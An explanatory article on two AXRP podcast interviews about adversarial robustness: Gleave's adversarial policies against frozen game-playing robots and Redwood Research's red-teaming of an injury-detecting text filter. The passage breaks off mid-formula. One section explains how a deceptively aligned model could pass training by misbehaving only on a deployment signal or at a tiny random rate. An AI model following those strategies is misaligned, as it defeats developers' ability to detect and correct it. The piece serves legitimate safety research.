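# Daniel Filan's AXRP interviews with Adam Gleave and Daniel Ziegler on adversarial robustness

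## The two interviews and the guests' reasons for studying robustness

On AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their papers and how the work might reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence. Filan defines existential risk on the podcast's *About* page as the risk of a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's future potential. Two of the episodes deal with adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when someone searches for inputs or situations that make it fail. Filan interviews Adam Gleave in episode 1 (11 December 2020) and Daniel Ziegler in episode 17 (21 August 2022).

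Filan started the podcast as a PhD candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021), his first three guests all came from there. One was Gleave, a graduate student supervised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Filan's first episode, *Adversarial Policies with Adam Gleave* (2020), is named after the paper it discusses, *Adversarial Policies* (2019) by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, in which one game-playing agent learns to make another lose. Filan already knew the work, since the paper's acknowledgements list him among twelve people who commented on drafts.

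Ziegler had been a machine learning engineer on OpenAI's alignment team. By the time of Filan's episode 17, *Training for Very High Reliability* (2022), he led the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, a nonprofit less than a year old with about a dozen technical staff. He discussed *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which describes an attempt to build a text filter that almost never misses a description of an injury.

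### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen to cause a model to make a mistake. In the best-known case, an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gives a completely different answer. Gleave calls the pattern white noise in his interview, but the attacker computes it for that particular classifier rather than generating it at random.

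Most research on such attacks limits the size of the change. If x is the original picture and f(x) the label that the classifier gives it, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change and ε is a small number. In one common version, p = ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε. Because the change is too small to notice, the altered picture has the same right answer as the original, so a computer can tell whether the attack worked without asking a person.

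Both guests think this is the wrong threat to study, for different reasons. Gleave objects that real attackers can rarely write arbitrary noise into a robot's sensors, and those who can have easier ways to break the robot. Gleave and colleagues use driving as an example. Pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a car's camera records, but only through physical actions, so they cannot make a building disappear. Gleave also cares more about systems that act than about systems that only label, because a wrong label does no harm until something acts on it.

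Ziegler's objection was that his team wanted to prevent a kind of behaviour whatever the input, and an input that triggers it need not resemble any normal one. Ziegler and colleagues let their attackers write any text they liked, partly because they expect that powerful misaligned systems could one day deliberately try to get around filters. He also told Filan that a typical academic score for robustness on a standard set of images might be around 50 per cent, whereas Redwood wanted "as many nines as we can" on ordinary inputs, meaning 99.9 per cent, 99.99 per cent and beyond.

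Without a limit on how much an input can be changed, researchers can't rely on the unaltered original for the right answer. In a game they can use the score to determine who won, but in Redwood's task people had to read the text and decide.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Developers search for inputs on which a model fails, add them to the training data with the correct answers, and retrain the model. Then they repeat the search, because the model may have learned little beyond those examples. The method's success depends on the search, since training cannot correct failures that nobody has found.

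### Gleave's case for testing

Gleave had not worked on adversarial examples before. He told Filan that he turned to them out of frustration with testing in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. This training produces a policy, the rule (here a neural network) that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In control theory, the older discipline of steering machines, most papers offer guarantees that a controller will work in a given setting. Gleave complained that reinforcement learning researchers train a policy and then check whether it seems to do the right thing. He granted that giving up the guarantees had helped the field make progress on problems that control theorists found difficult. But with real applications approaching, he wanted some of those guarantees back, from rigorous testing if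 theory could not provide them.

Gleave proposed testing that searches for the worst case. An engineer who checks for each failure she can think of will find only those failures. The policies Gleave attacked came from a team at OpenAI. He called the team's evaluation very good by the field's standards, but the policies still failed in ways nobody had foreseen. He compared his alternative to fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program many odd inputs until it breaks.

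Gleave also thought it a misconception that the work concerns only security. A policy might encounter a bad situation by chance, without an adversary, and the existence of such situations shows that its designers do not understand what it does. The second reason is stronger, because a situation that takes a long, deliberate search to find may be so rare that it never occurs by chance. Gleave himself said such a situation was unlikely to arise against harmless opponents.

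His other motive was to recruit. He said that one researcher cannot solve every problem of safe AI, and that people who would like to help can get stuck improving scores on existing benchmarks. A clear demonstration of a flaw might draw them in, as the original work on adversarial examples had done. He acknowledged that striking videos helped the paper get attention, and that other papers of his, which he considered technically just as important, had received far less.

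Filan asked how this fits with the larger goal of aligned AGI, which is AI with general human-level ability that does what people want. Some researchers start from a plan for building such a system, break it into components and work on those. Others, including Gleave, look for problems in current AI that could cause trouble later, and publicise them. How should the field divide its time between these approaches?

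Gleave thought that the two kinds of work complement each other. He placed adversarial policies and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) in a "trust" approach, in which someone trains a system, others inspect it, and nobody deploys it if it looks unsafe. These checks work with any training procedure. He thought companies would also want them, because regulators will probably step in wherever safety is critical and because a public failure is bad press. But he said that if a training procedure inherently produces bad systems, testing is "only going to buy you time", and developers will eventually need a better procedure.

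A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose that every system a procedure produces is dangerous and that the tests miss one in a hundred. If developers keep retraining and retesting, and the misses are independent, the chance that a dangerous system has passed after n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which exceeds one half at the 69th attempt. Better tests would delay this, but the system that eventually passed would still be dangerous. Gleave did hope that published attacks would encourage work on defences, in which case testing would also improve training.

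He also worried that the plan-first researchers would get little feedback on whether their designs were any good, because in 2020 he believed AGI was quite a way off. He preferred near-term problems that are also likely to matter later, though he did not want all research to be of that kind. Filan pointed out that the distance to AGI also counts against near-term work, since far-off systems may not share the flaws of present ones.

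### Ziegler's case: rare catastrophes

Ziegler is a planner by Filan's division. He started with a view of what makes alignment hard and chose an experiment to fit one part of it. He credited the view to Paul Christiano, whom Filan (2021) had introduced in an earlier episode as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and the former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team.

One part of the difficulty is scalable oversight, which means judging an AI's work correctly even when the work is hard for people to evaluate. People want powerful AI for tasks they cannot do themselves, and often they cannot assess the results either. Filan gave the example of Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive. The company wants to reward decisions that raise its long-run profit, but it cannot be sure which ones do. Ziegler replied that people could judge many such decisions well enough if they could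 look years ahead and nothing were optimising against their judgement. He thought both conditions usually fail.

The other part is avoiding rare catastrophes, which would remain a problem even if oversight were completely solved. Overseers might be able to score every action perfectly during training, but the scoring may require many people, or many runs of the AI itself, making it impractical for every action once the system is in use. The system would then have to act correctly without it, every time or very nearly, because an intelligent enough system could do irreversible damage in a handful of actions.

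Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, approaches the same division from the opposite side, by describing a situation in which catastrophes are not a concern. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change expected utility, supposing that the AI is aligned at every later step. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can train on new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to fall short of an aligned model by a total of no more than the order of

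ρk√T.

Spread over T decisions, that is a loss of about ρk/√T each, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The AI makes mistakes, people score them and retrain it, and each lesson is cheap. (The mathematical guarantee behind this covers only convex training problems, where the error surface has a single bowl shape. Neural networks are not like that, and Christiano relies on a heuristic argument that they will behave similarly.)

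The bound is useful only if ρ is small. If one decision can hand control of the world to the AI, ρ is as large as everything at stake and the bound guarantees nothing. However good the scoring is, the AI can't be retrained after such a mistake.

Christiano chose to work on the low-stakes problem first because he could define it, whereas he did not quite know how to formulate catastrophes. Redwood worked on catastrophes, and in *Redwood Research's current project*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) thanks Christiano for suggesting a project along these lines. In Ziegler and colleagues' set-up, a system receives an input x and produces an output y, and a predicate c(x, y) indicates whether the output is catastrophic. People can evaluate c during training, but doing so for every output in deployment is too slow or expensive. Ziegler and colleagues therefore take oversight as given and aim for high-stakes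 reliability, which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing the task well. Shlegeris suggests that for a future system, the forbidden behaviour might be "kill everyone" or "deceive your creators". The experiment uses a sentence that injures a character in a story as a stand-in for such behaviour.

Filan asked how low the risk should be. Ziegler gave no figure but said it must be "very, very low", and added that some rate of recoverable errors might be acceptable.

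### How a deceptive model could get through training

Filan also asked which side of the division deception falls on. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training but has a different goal that it would act on later. Ziegler put deception mainly with the rare catastrophes, because a model can satisfy a perfect overseer throughout training and fail afterwards. He added that weak oversight makes the problem worse, because the model may then have learned to fool whatever checks its developers could perform.

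Such a model has to misbehave when the consequences are serious but not while its developers can still correct it. It could misbehave only when it detects a clear sign of deployment, such as a striking difference from anything in training. Or it could misbehave at random, without detecting deployment at all, but so rarely that training would probably not reveal it. If the model misbehaves once in ten million outputs and developers check a million, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. Over a billion outputs in deployment, the expected number of failures is a hundred.

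Ziegler used these two strategies to explain why his project had two measures. The first, relevant to random failure, was how often the filter missed an injury in-distribution, meaning on text from the same source as the ordinary training data, with nobody searching for failures. The second was how hard it was for people to find adversarial examples. This is relevant to the model that waits, because the unusual situations that attackers build stand in for whatever would signal that training is over.

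He called the correspondence very loose, and there are reasons to agree. If developers check n outputs and find no failures, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/n. A model that has set its failure rate low enough to get through training will fall below that threshold unless the final check is much larger than the training was. If a model instead waits for a sign before failing, testers may be unable to fake that sign. Filan mentioned a Bitcoin blockchain, the currency's public record of transactions, so long that it could only exist some years from now.

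Filan then said he found it very plausible that a model could steer the world into conditions that did not occur in training and fail only there, and he asked whether this could be measured. Ziegler agreed that a model might do this, but said that steering the world so that it can fail later would already be catastrophic or at least unacceptable, and that the oversight procedure ought to detect the attempt and stop it. He said in 2022 that this was difficult to measure directly because researchers did not have systems that try to steer their future situations in this way. Filan suggested approximating it by letting the story generator continue from its own output, sentence after sentence, and looking for injuries anywhere along the way. Ziegler thought that was reasonable, though he expected the stories to become duller rather than more violent.

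Ziegler's reply works if overseers can recognise steering when they see it. Training will then penalise steering under ordinary conditions, so the model must again steer either on a signal or at random, the two strategies that the two measures address. But steering need not have a recognisable form. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and arrives in tiny pieces. No single decision there is high-stakes, but things can still go badly wrong if people understand none of the pieces. Ziegler's answer thus makes Filan's case a problem of scalable oversight, which Redwood's experiment assumes is solved. His answer also requires someone to be watching. If the model first steers after deployment, when checking every output takes too much work, a filter that takes less work has to catch it.

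## Gleave's experiments: training one game player to beat another

To search for unforeseen failures, Gleave and colleagues froze the game-playing policies from OpenAI so that they could no longer learn, then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy against each one solely to beat it. The frozen policy is the victim, the new one is an adversarial policy, and the player that uses the new one is the attacker.

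### Freezing the victim

In a two-player game, what happens next depends on both players. In state s the attacker takes an action a_α, the victim takes an action a_ν, and the rules T give the probability of each possible next state. If both players are learning, each trains against an opponent that keeps changing. Once the victim's policy π_ν is fixed, the victim is just another part of the attacker's surroundings, and the attacker faces a one-player problem with the rules

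T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), where a_ν ~ π_ν(· | s).

The last part means the victim picks its action at random, with the probabilities its policy gives for that state. The attacker tries to maximise its expected total reward, Σ γᵗR_α, where γ (0.99 in these experiments) makes later rewards count slightly less. The only reward came at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The attacker got no extra reward for standing up or for playing the game as a person would.

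The attacker can only play against the victim and observe its actions. It has no access to the victim's network. Earlier attacks assumed much more control. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), for instance, describes attackers who make small changes directly to a policy's input.

Filan asked how different the new attack was, given that the victim's input is a list of joint positions and angles, which the attacker changes whenever it moves. Gleave replied that the attacker cannot set these values freely. Limbs cannot pass through each other in the simulator, joints have limited movement, and a goalkeeper that leaves its area loses.

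Freezing the victim favours the attacker. Gleave said that if someone could wipe his memory after every game of chess, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. But Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

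### The four games

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, introduced the games and trained the victims. Two simulated robots compete in each game:

- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker wins if it fails.
- *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoid robots wrestle in a round arena, and the winner is the one still standing after the other falls.
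- *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each robot senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's.

The victims learned by self-play, with each player training against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for only 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the shortest victim run, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers for each victim, each starting from a different random network, and reported the best one's results over 1,000 games.

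Filan noticed that the attacker in the penalty game was always the goalkeeper. Gleave said his team had tried both roles early on and chose the one that worked better, before improving the method. A goalkeeper only needs the kicker to malfunction, whereas an attacking kicker would have to disable the goalkeeper and then score. He suspected such a kicker policy exists but would be much harder to train.

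The scoring also rewarded attackers for a kind of win that had earned the victims' training partners nothing. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker 1,000 points for stopping the runner if the blocker was still standing at the end, and none if it had fallen. Gleave and colleagues counted both as wins. The runner lost 1,000 points either way, so it had a strong incentive to learn to get past a fallen blocker, but its training partners had little incentive to try to win from the ground.

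### You Shall Not Pass

The normal blocker, which had trained alongside the victim, won 47 per cent of games against it, while the attacker won 86 per cent. The attacker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the victim fell over without being touched.

Not every strange opponent had this effect. Gleave and colleagues tested a blocker that moved at random and another that did not move at all, and each won less than 1 per cent of games.

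They then blinded the runner by replacing its information about the opponent's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They left its network unchanged and had it play the same two blockers again.

| Runner | Games won by normal blocker | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded to its opponent | 78% | 1% |

The runner won 99 per cent of games when it couldn't see the attacker, so the attack must work through what the runner observes. If the attacker had been winning by physically getting in the way, blinding the runner should not have helped. Against the normal blocker, which does get in the way, the blinded runner did worse.

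The blockers also have no single ranking that holds against every runner, since the attacker does better than the normal blocker against the normal runner (first row) but worse against the blinded runner (second row). The results form a cycle, like rock-paper-scissors with four members. The attacker beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the attacker. A game with such a cycle is called non-transitive. This surprised Gleave and colleagues because the real sports look transitive, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

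### Penalties, sumo and ants

Gleave and colleagues report that in one match-up of the penalty game, the attacker won 93 per cent of games, compared with 80 per cent for a normal goalkeeper. *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) describes the attacking goalkeeper dropping to the ground and wiggling its legs while the kicker dances sideways, stamps its feet and falls over.

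Gleave told Filan that a goalkeeper moving at random looked similar but didn't have the same effect. In the paper, however, random and motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of penalty games, so some kickers often failed to score even when the goalkeeper wasn't trying to stop them. The attacker still did much better, but the contrast Gleave described is far clearer in You Shall Not Pass.

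This kind of attack is harder in sumo, because a wrestler that falls over loses immediately. The attacker learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two victims, less than normal opponents did. The rules helped the attacker here too. Bansal and colleagues scored a game as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, while Gleave and colleagues gave the opponent a win.

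The attack worked poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they thought a victim is easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of the numbers the victim observes. A humanoid's joint positions supply 24 of these numbers, while an ant's supply 15. But Gleave admitted to Filan that the ant's stability confounds the comparison. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, so it is hard to knock over whatever it observes, whereas a humanoid must balance constantly.

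Filan suggested pitting an ant attacker against a humanoid victim, which would reduce what the attacker controls without making the victim steadier. Gleave liked the idea, but his team had not tried it because OpenAI had no such pairing. The team attacked only policies that OpenAI had already trained, so that nobody could blame the results on the team's own training.

### What happened inside the victim's network

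Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victim's activations, the numbers its network computes between receiving an input and choosing an action. They fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions, to the activations against one normal opponent, then calculated how probable the activations against other opponents were under that model.

The attacker produced the least probable activations in the victim. Other normal opponents produced fairly ordinary activations, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as improbable as those produced by random play. In the interview, Gleave said that activations against a random opponent were much more likely than those against the attacker, which he took as a sign that the attacker does more than show the victim something unfamiliar. In the paper, however, the activations from random play were only slightly more likely than those from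 the attack.

That makes the activations weaker evidence for his conclusion, though the win rates still support it. Random play disturbed the network's activations almost as much as the attacker did, but it won almost no games of You Shall Not Pass, so unusual activations alone can't be enough to make the runner fall. The attacker must have found particular unusual inputs that make it fall.

Filan asked how the attack fools the network. Gleave's best guess was that self-play teaches a policy to use any feature that helps against its usual opponent, even an unreliable one. If the way a goalkeeper faces normally predicts where it will dive, a kicker might learn to step the other way. An attacker could then twist its limbs into an extreme position and make the kicker take such a large step that it loses its balance. Gleave said "we don't have a great understanding" of the cause.

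He also mentioned that the victims had withstood random pushes in OpenAI's tests. But when Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo player to simulated wind, they set its observations of an opponent to zero. The player kept its balance, but it wasn't receiving the input that Gleave's attackers exploit.

### Retraining the victim

Adversarial training was the natural defence, and Gleave and colleagues tried it in You Shall Not Pass. They trained one copy of the runner against the attacker alone. A second copy, as Gleave (2020) explains in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, met the attacker in half its games and the normal blocker in the other half. The attacker's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent against both. The first copy forgot how to play the normal blocker. The second largely remembered, although the normal blocker now won 57 per cent of games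 instead of 48. (The paper's figures for the original runner differ by a point from one passage to another.)

They then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. New attackers won at least as often as the first had. In the match-up that Gleave and colleagues show in their slides, the new attacker won 88 per cent of games against the retrained runner and 76 per cent against the original, which it had not trained against. The new attacker still lay on the ground, but it now tripped the runner up.

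Gleave took the change of tactics as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, though he allowed that it might have other failures nobody had found. The win rate does not show an improvement. The runner won 14 per cent of games against the first attacker and, after retraining, 12 per cent against the new one. The new attacker won by tripping the runner, which is at least physical interference, so perhaps retraining had removed the easiest ways to confuse the runner from a distance. One round of retraining in one game is weak evidence for that, because an attacker that learns to win by tripping may never learn other tactics that would still work.

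### Why self-play left the weakness in place

The victims had trained by self-play for hundreds of millions of time steps against opponents trying to beat them. Filan suggested that non-transitivity might explain why they could still be beaten.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define a transitive game as one in which every player v has a rating f(v), and the result of v against w is

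φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In such a game, a player that beats its latest opponent has a higher rating and so also beats everyone that opponent could beat, which means self-play produces steady progress. In rock-paper-scissors, self-play can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, with each policy beating the previous one but no overall improvement. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges in two-player zero-sum games where both players see everything, but that in other games it can cycle and leave policies that are easy to exploit. Balduzzi and colleagues say that cycles are common when players move simultaneously, as these robots do.

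Gleave agreed that non-transitivity makes self-play harder. When Filan asked how to measure it, Gleave had no good answer, because it depends on which policies one considers as well as on the game. For example, someone could modify a perfect player to resign when it recognises one weak opponent. The weak opponent would then beat a nearly perfect player, creating a new cycle in the game.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, so one could in principle compare their sizes. But the split requires choosing which players to include and how much weight to give each, which brings back Gleave's difficulty. They also point out that a player that seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen. For example, rock would seem useless to someone who had seen only rock and paper, because they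 wouldn't know that it beats scissors.

Gleave thought developers could partly detect the danger without training an attacker, by running self-play several times from different random starts and looking for cycles among the results. Bansal and colleagues had already seen something similar when, after very long training, some of their policies did well against familiar opponents but badly against those from separate runs. When they trained three policies together, each facing the others at random, the best humanoid wrestler from that pool did significantly better than the best one trained by ordinary self-play.

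Filan then pointed out that self-play also consists of training one policy to beat another for a while and then repeating the process. He asked whether much of it was just a series of silly tricks, each found and then patched. Gleave said he couldn't tell from his results, but he expected that many training steps exploit some bug in the current opponent, while others make the policy generally better. Ordinary self-play updates both players after short periods, whereas his attackers trained against the same victim for 20 million steps. That gave them time to get close to a best response, the policy that does as well as possible against that particular opponent.

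Filan observed that if a policy trains against a copy of itself, both have the same blind spots and neither is likely to find them. Gleave agreed, and said the problem also applies to games with different roles, where the players are not copies but have only trained against each other. If the blocker never exploits a weakness in the runner, training won't correct it. He thought training against a varied population of opponents would probably help.

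The best evidence for this came from a variation Gleave described in the interview, in which his team started the attack training from a normal self-play opponent instead of a random network. This opponent already won many games, but the training did not improve it at all. So the change in scoring can't be the only reason lying on the ground had gone undiscovered. The two players had settled into a local equilibrium, in which small changes to either policy bring no gain, although a very different policy would.

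Gleave had not expected training from a random start to work, because a new player gets no reward until it happens to beat a capable victim. His co-author Michael Dennis kept trying until it did. For the same reason, Gleave suspected that this procedure misses other adversarial policies.

### What a successful attack can prove

The standard of robustness in a zero-sum game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. A policy's exploitability is how far its result against the worst possible opponent falls short of what an equilibrium policy would guarantee. If u(π, α) is the win rate of a victim π against an attacker α, then for any attacker that someone has found,

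min over all α of u(π, α) ≤ u(π, α_found).

The attack on the runner therefore proves that its worst-case win rate is at most 14 per cent. It also proves that the runner and the normal blocker were not in equilibrium, because a blocker could gain 39 percentage points by switching to the attacker's policy. We can be sure of both results without understanding why the attack works. This is what Gleave means when he recommends attacks as a way of "constructively lower bounding" exploitability.

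The true worst case may be even worse, because a trained attacker can miss weaknesses. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues tested one on simple poker players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player that always calls, it found only 69 per cent of the possible winnings, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge found 99 per cent. Against a player that acts at random, the trained attacker found 99 per cent and the older method 65. Later attacks on the same kind of victim have also done better than Gleave's. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), for example, reports significantly higher rates of wins and draws for an attacker trained with the help of a model that imitates the victim.

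Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player that loses to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as a player that always resigns, so they suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. The robots did badly by that measure, since eight hours on four cores was enough to beat them. But Gleave told Filan that they were "pretty good kickers, but they're not about to win the World Cup". In his talk *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), he said the results could mean either that the victims were stupid or that the attacks were strong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes using the same frozen-victim method against much better players.

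The proof also depends on the players having opposed interests. In a cooperative game, an attacker can lower its partner's score by refusing to do its share, but this would hurt any partner, so it reveals no flaw in this one. Gleave and colleagues avoided driving as a test for this reason, treating it as a collaborative game in which even the best policy may be exploitable. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, rule out pure sabotage by allowing only attackers whose policy would be the best possible choice with at least one partner. Russell and Dennis worked on both this paper and Gleave's.

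A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. The ants may have done well because they are robust, or only because 20 million training steps from five random starts did not find their weaknesses. Gleave told Filan that nobody can be sure they have tested every possible attack, and that mathematically verifying a neural network's behaviour remained very hard, especially in an environment whose workings are unknown. He hoped that interpretability might eventually provide some of the confidence that searching for attacks cannot.

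## Ziegler's experiment: people searching for errors in a text filter

Unlike Gleave, Redwood Research had no game score to show whether an attack had worked, so it paid people to look for mistakes in its filter.

### The story generator and its filter

Ziegler and colleagues built a system that takes three sentences of a story and adds a fourth. The generator, which writes the new sentence, is GPT-Neo, an openly available language model that they trained further on stories from FanFiction.net. A smaller model, the classifier, then takes all four sentences and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the new one is to introduce an injury. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system discards the sentence and the generator writes another. After 100 rejections, the system stops and outputs nothing.

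An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and to have begun by the end of the new sentence. Illness and death counted, as did a sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Fan fiction still raised edge cases. In Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an eight-page document of them, under which harm to vampires counted but harm to skeletons did not.

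The team trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 human-labelled snippets, each made up of a three-sentence prompt and the sentence that follows. About a tenth contained injuries. Injuries are much rarer in ordinary fan fiction, so the team had used simple rules to pick out likely passages, such as looking for "sliced" near a word like "sword" but not near "bread".

### Three attacks

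In the first round of adversarial training, contractors wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if its score was below 5 per cent and they believed it still described an injury. This round produced 1,492 training examples.

Labelling snippets is much quicker than writing them, so the team next had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrase the contractors' snippets. People then labelled only the paraphrases that the classifier had accepted as safe. They found injuries in only 21 per cent of the 12,514 paraphrases in the training data, and the classifier had been right about most of the rest.

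In the last round, contractors started with a snippet that already described an injury and edited it until the classifier accepted it, without removing the injury. They had two tools. One highlighted the words with the most influence on the score, as measured by the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. The other let a contractor click on a word and see plausible replacements from another language model, ranked by how much they lowered the score. This round added 4,904 examples.

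The low yield of the paraphrases helps explain why the team did not automate the whole search. A program can swap words until the classifier's output changes, but the swaps may also remove the injury, so someone has to check that the text still describes one. Ziegler pointed out that if another model could make this check reliably, Redwood should have used that model as the classifier.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan asked why the team had chosen a task with no automatic test for failures. Ziegler thought it more realistic, because people will not be able to write a formal test for the catastrophes that matter. Researchers with an automatic test may also be tempted to run it far more often than real overseers could.

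### How long an error took to find

Redwood trained four classifiers, one without adversarial examples and three that added the rounds one at a time. All four used the same number of snippets, so a gain could not come merely from having more data. Contractors then attacked them with the tools for 14 days. They worked on a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which it was, and other people confirmed that the results described injuries. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tools. These are the average times to find one adversarial example, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

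| Attack | No adversarial training | All three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With tools | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without tools | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time either way. The fully trained classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier classifiers, and most of the examples that fooled it had the same effect on the earlier ones. Training had therefore fixed some errors without introducing many new ones.

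The errors that remained were less blatant. The original classifier missed a snippet in which a character is told to look at his hand, asks what about it, and gets the answer "It's your only one!" The worst of ten sampled misses by the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. This comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier, though the researcher did not know which classifier had missed each snippet.

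When Redwood first announced its results, in May 2022, it had timed contractors only with the tools. It estimated that finding an error cost about $8 that way, compared with about $10,000 by labelling random text. A reader objected that the fair comparison was with a contractor who had no tools. One of the researchers guessed at the time that the word-replacement tool made attacks about ten times faster. Redwood later ran the direct comparison and published it in September, after Ziegler's interview with Filan. The tools made contractors about 1.5 times faster against the original classifier and 1.7 times faster against the final one.

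Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned in May whether the project had worked at all. He had hoped for a gain of many orders of magnitude, so that nobody could find an error unaided. A doubling could matter if developers could combine several, but he suspected that the first is much easier to achieve than the rest. Even if they were all equally easy, it would take seven more to raise the time needed to find an error from 26 minutes to more than a 40-hour working week.

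Redwood replied that its team had hoped for more, but maintained that the classifier was quite robust compared with ordinary models. It guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure. The later figure of 44 minutes does not refute this, because most of what the contractors found was borderline.

### Errors on ordinary text

To measure errors in-distribution, Redwood collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for violence. At least two people labelled each one, and they found 2,447 injuries.

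| Classifier | Injuries missed | Harmless sentences rejected | Estimated injuries per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| Adds handwritten examples | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| Adds paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| Adds tool-assisted edits | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

Adversarial training brought no measurable gain here. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent, so even a large improvement could have gone undetected. But Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where misses are common enough to compare, and again found no meaningful difference.

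The system used a strict threshold, rejecting any sentence that scored above roughly 0.2 per cent. The threshold alone cut injuries from about 2.4 per cent of the generator's sentences to about 0.003 per cent of the system's output. It also led the system to reject about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this matters little in a story because the generator can draw another.

Redwood chose the thresholds by asking people to compare filtered with unfiltered sentences, counting a tie as half a win for each. It then used the strictest setting at which it could be confident that the filtered sentence would win at least 48 per cent of the time. In a final check on 5,000 prompts, the filtered sentences won between 49.2 and 49.6 per cent of the time. Ziegler told Filan that this comparison was meant to measure the alignment tax, the usefulness lost for the sake of safety. Without such a measure,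 a classifier that rejected everything would look perfect.

### Why the failure rate needed an unusual estimator

The last column of the table is not simply the number of misses divided by the number of accepted sentences. Filan said he did not understand what was wrong with the normal way of calculating it.

Ziegler explained that the two methods measure different things. The labelled snippets came straight from the generator, with one sentence per prompt, whereas the finished system keeps generating sentences until the classifier accepts one. After a violent prompt it may need 20 attempts, and on each one the classifier could wrongly accept a sentence that describes an injury. Such prompts are scarce among the accepted snippets because the classifier rejects most of their continuations, but the finished system still has to complete them.

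Suppose a calm prompt and a violent prompt are equally common, and the generator writes 1,000 sentences for each. The classifier accepts 900 sentences for the calm prompt and 100 for the violent one, and each accepted group contains one missed injury. Dividing total misses by total accepted sentences gives 2/1,000, or 0.2 per cent. But the system produces one sentence each time it receives a prompt, so its failure rate is the average of 1/900 for the calm prompt and 1/100 for the violent one, or about 0.56 per cent.

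Ziegler and colleagues correct for this by giving each accepted snippet a weight of one divided by its prompt's acceptance rate. If p(x) is the share of sentences that the classifier accepts after prompt x, and c(x, y) is 1 when sentence y introduces an injury and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

F = Σ w(x) c(x, y) / Σ w(x), with w(x) = 1/p(x),

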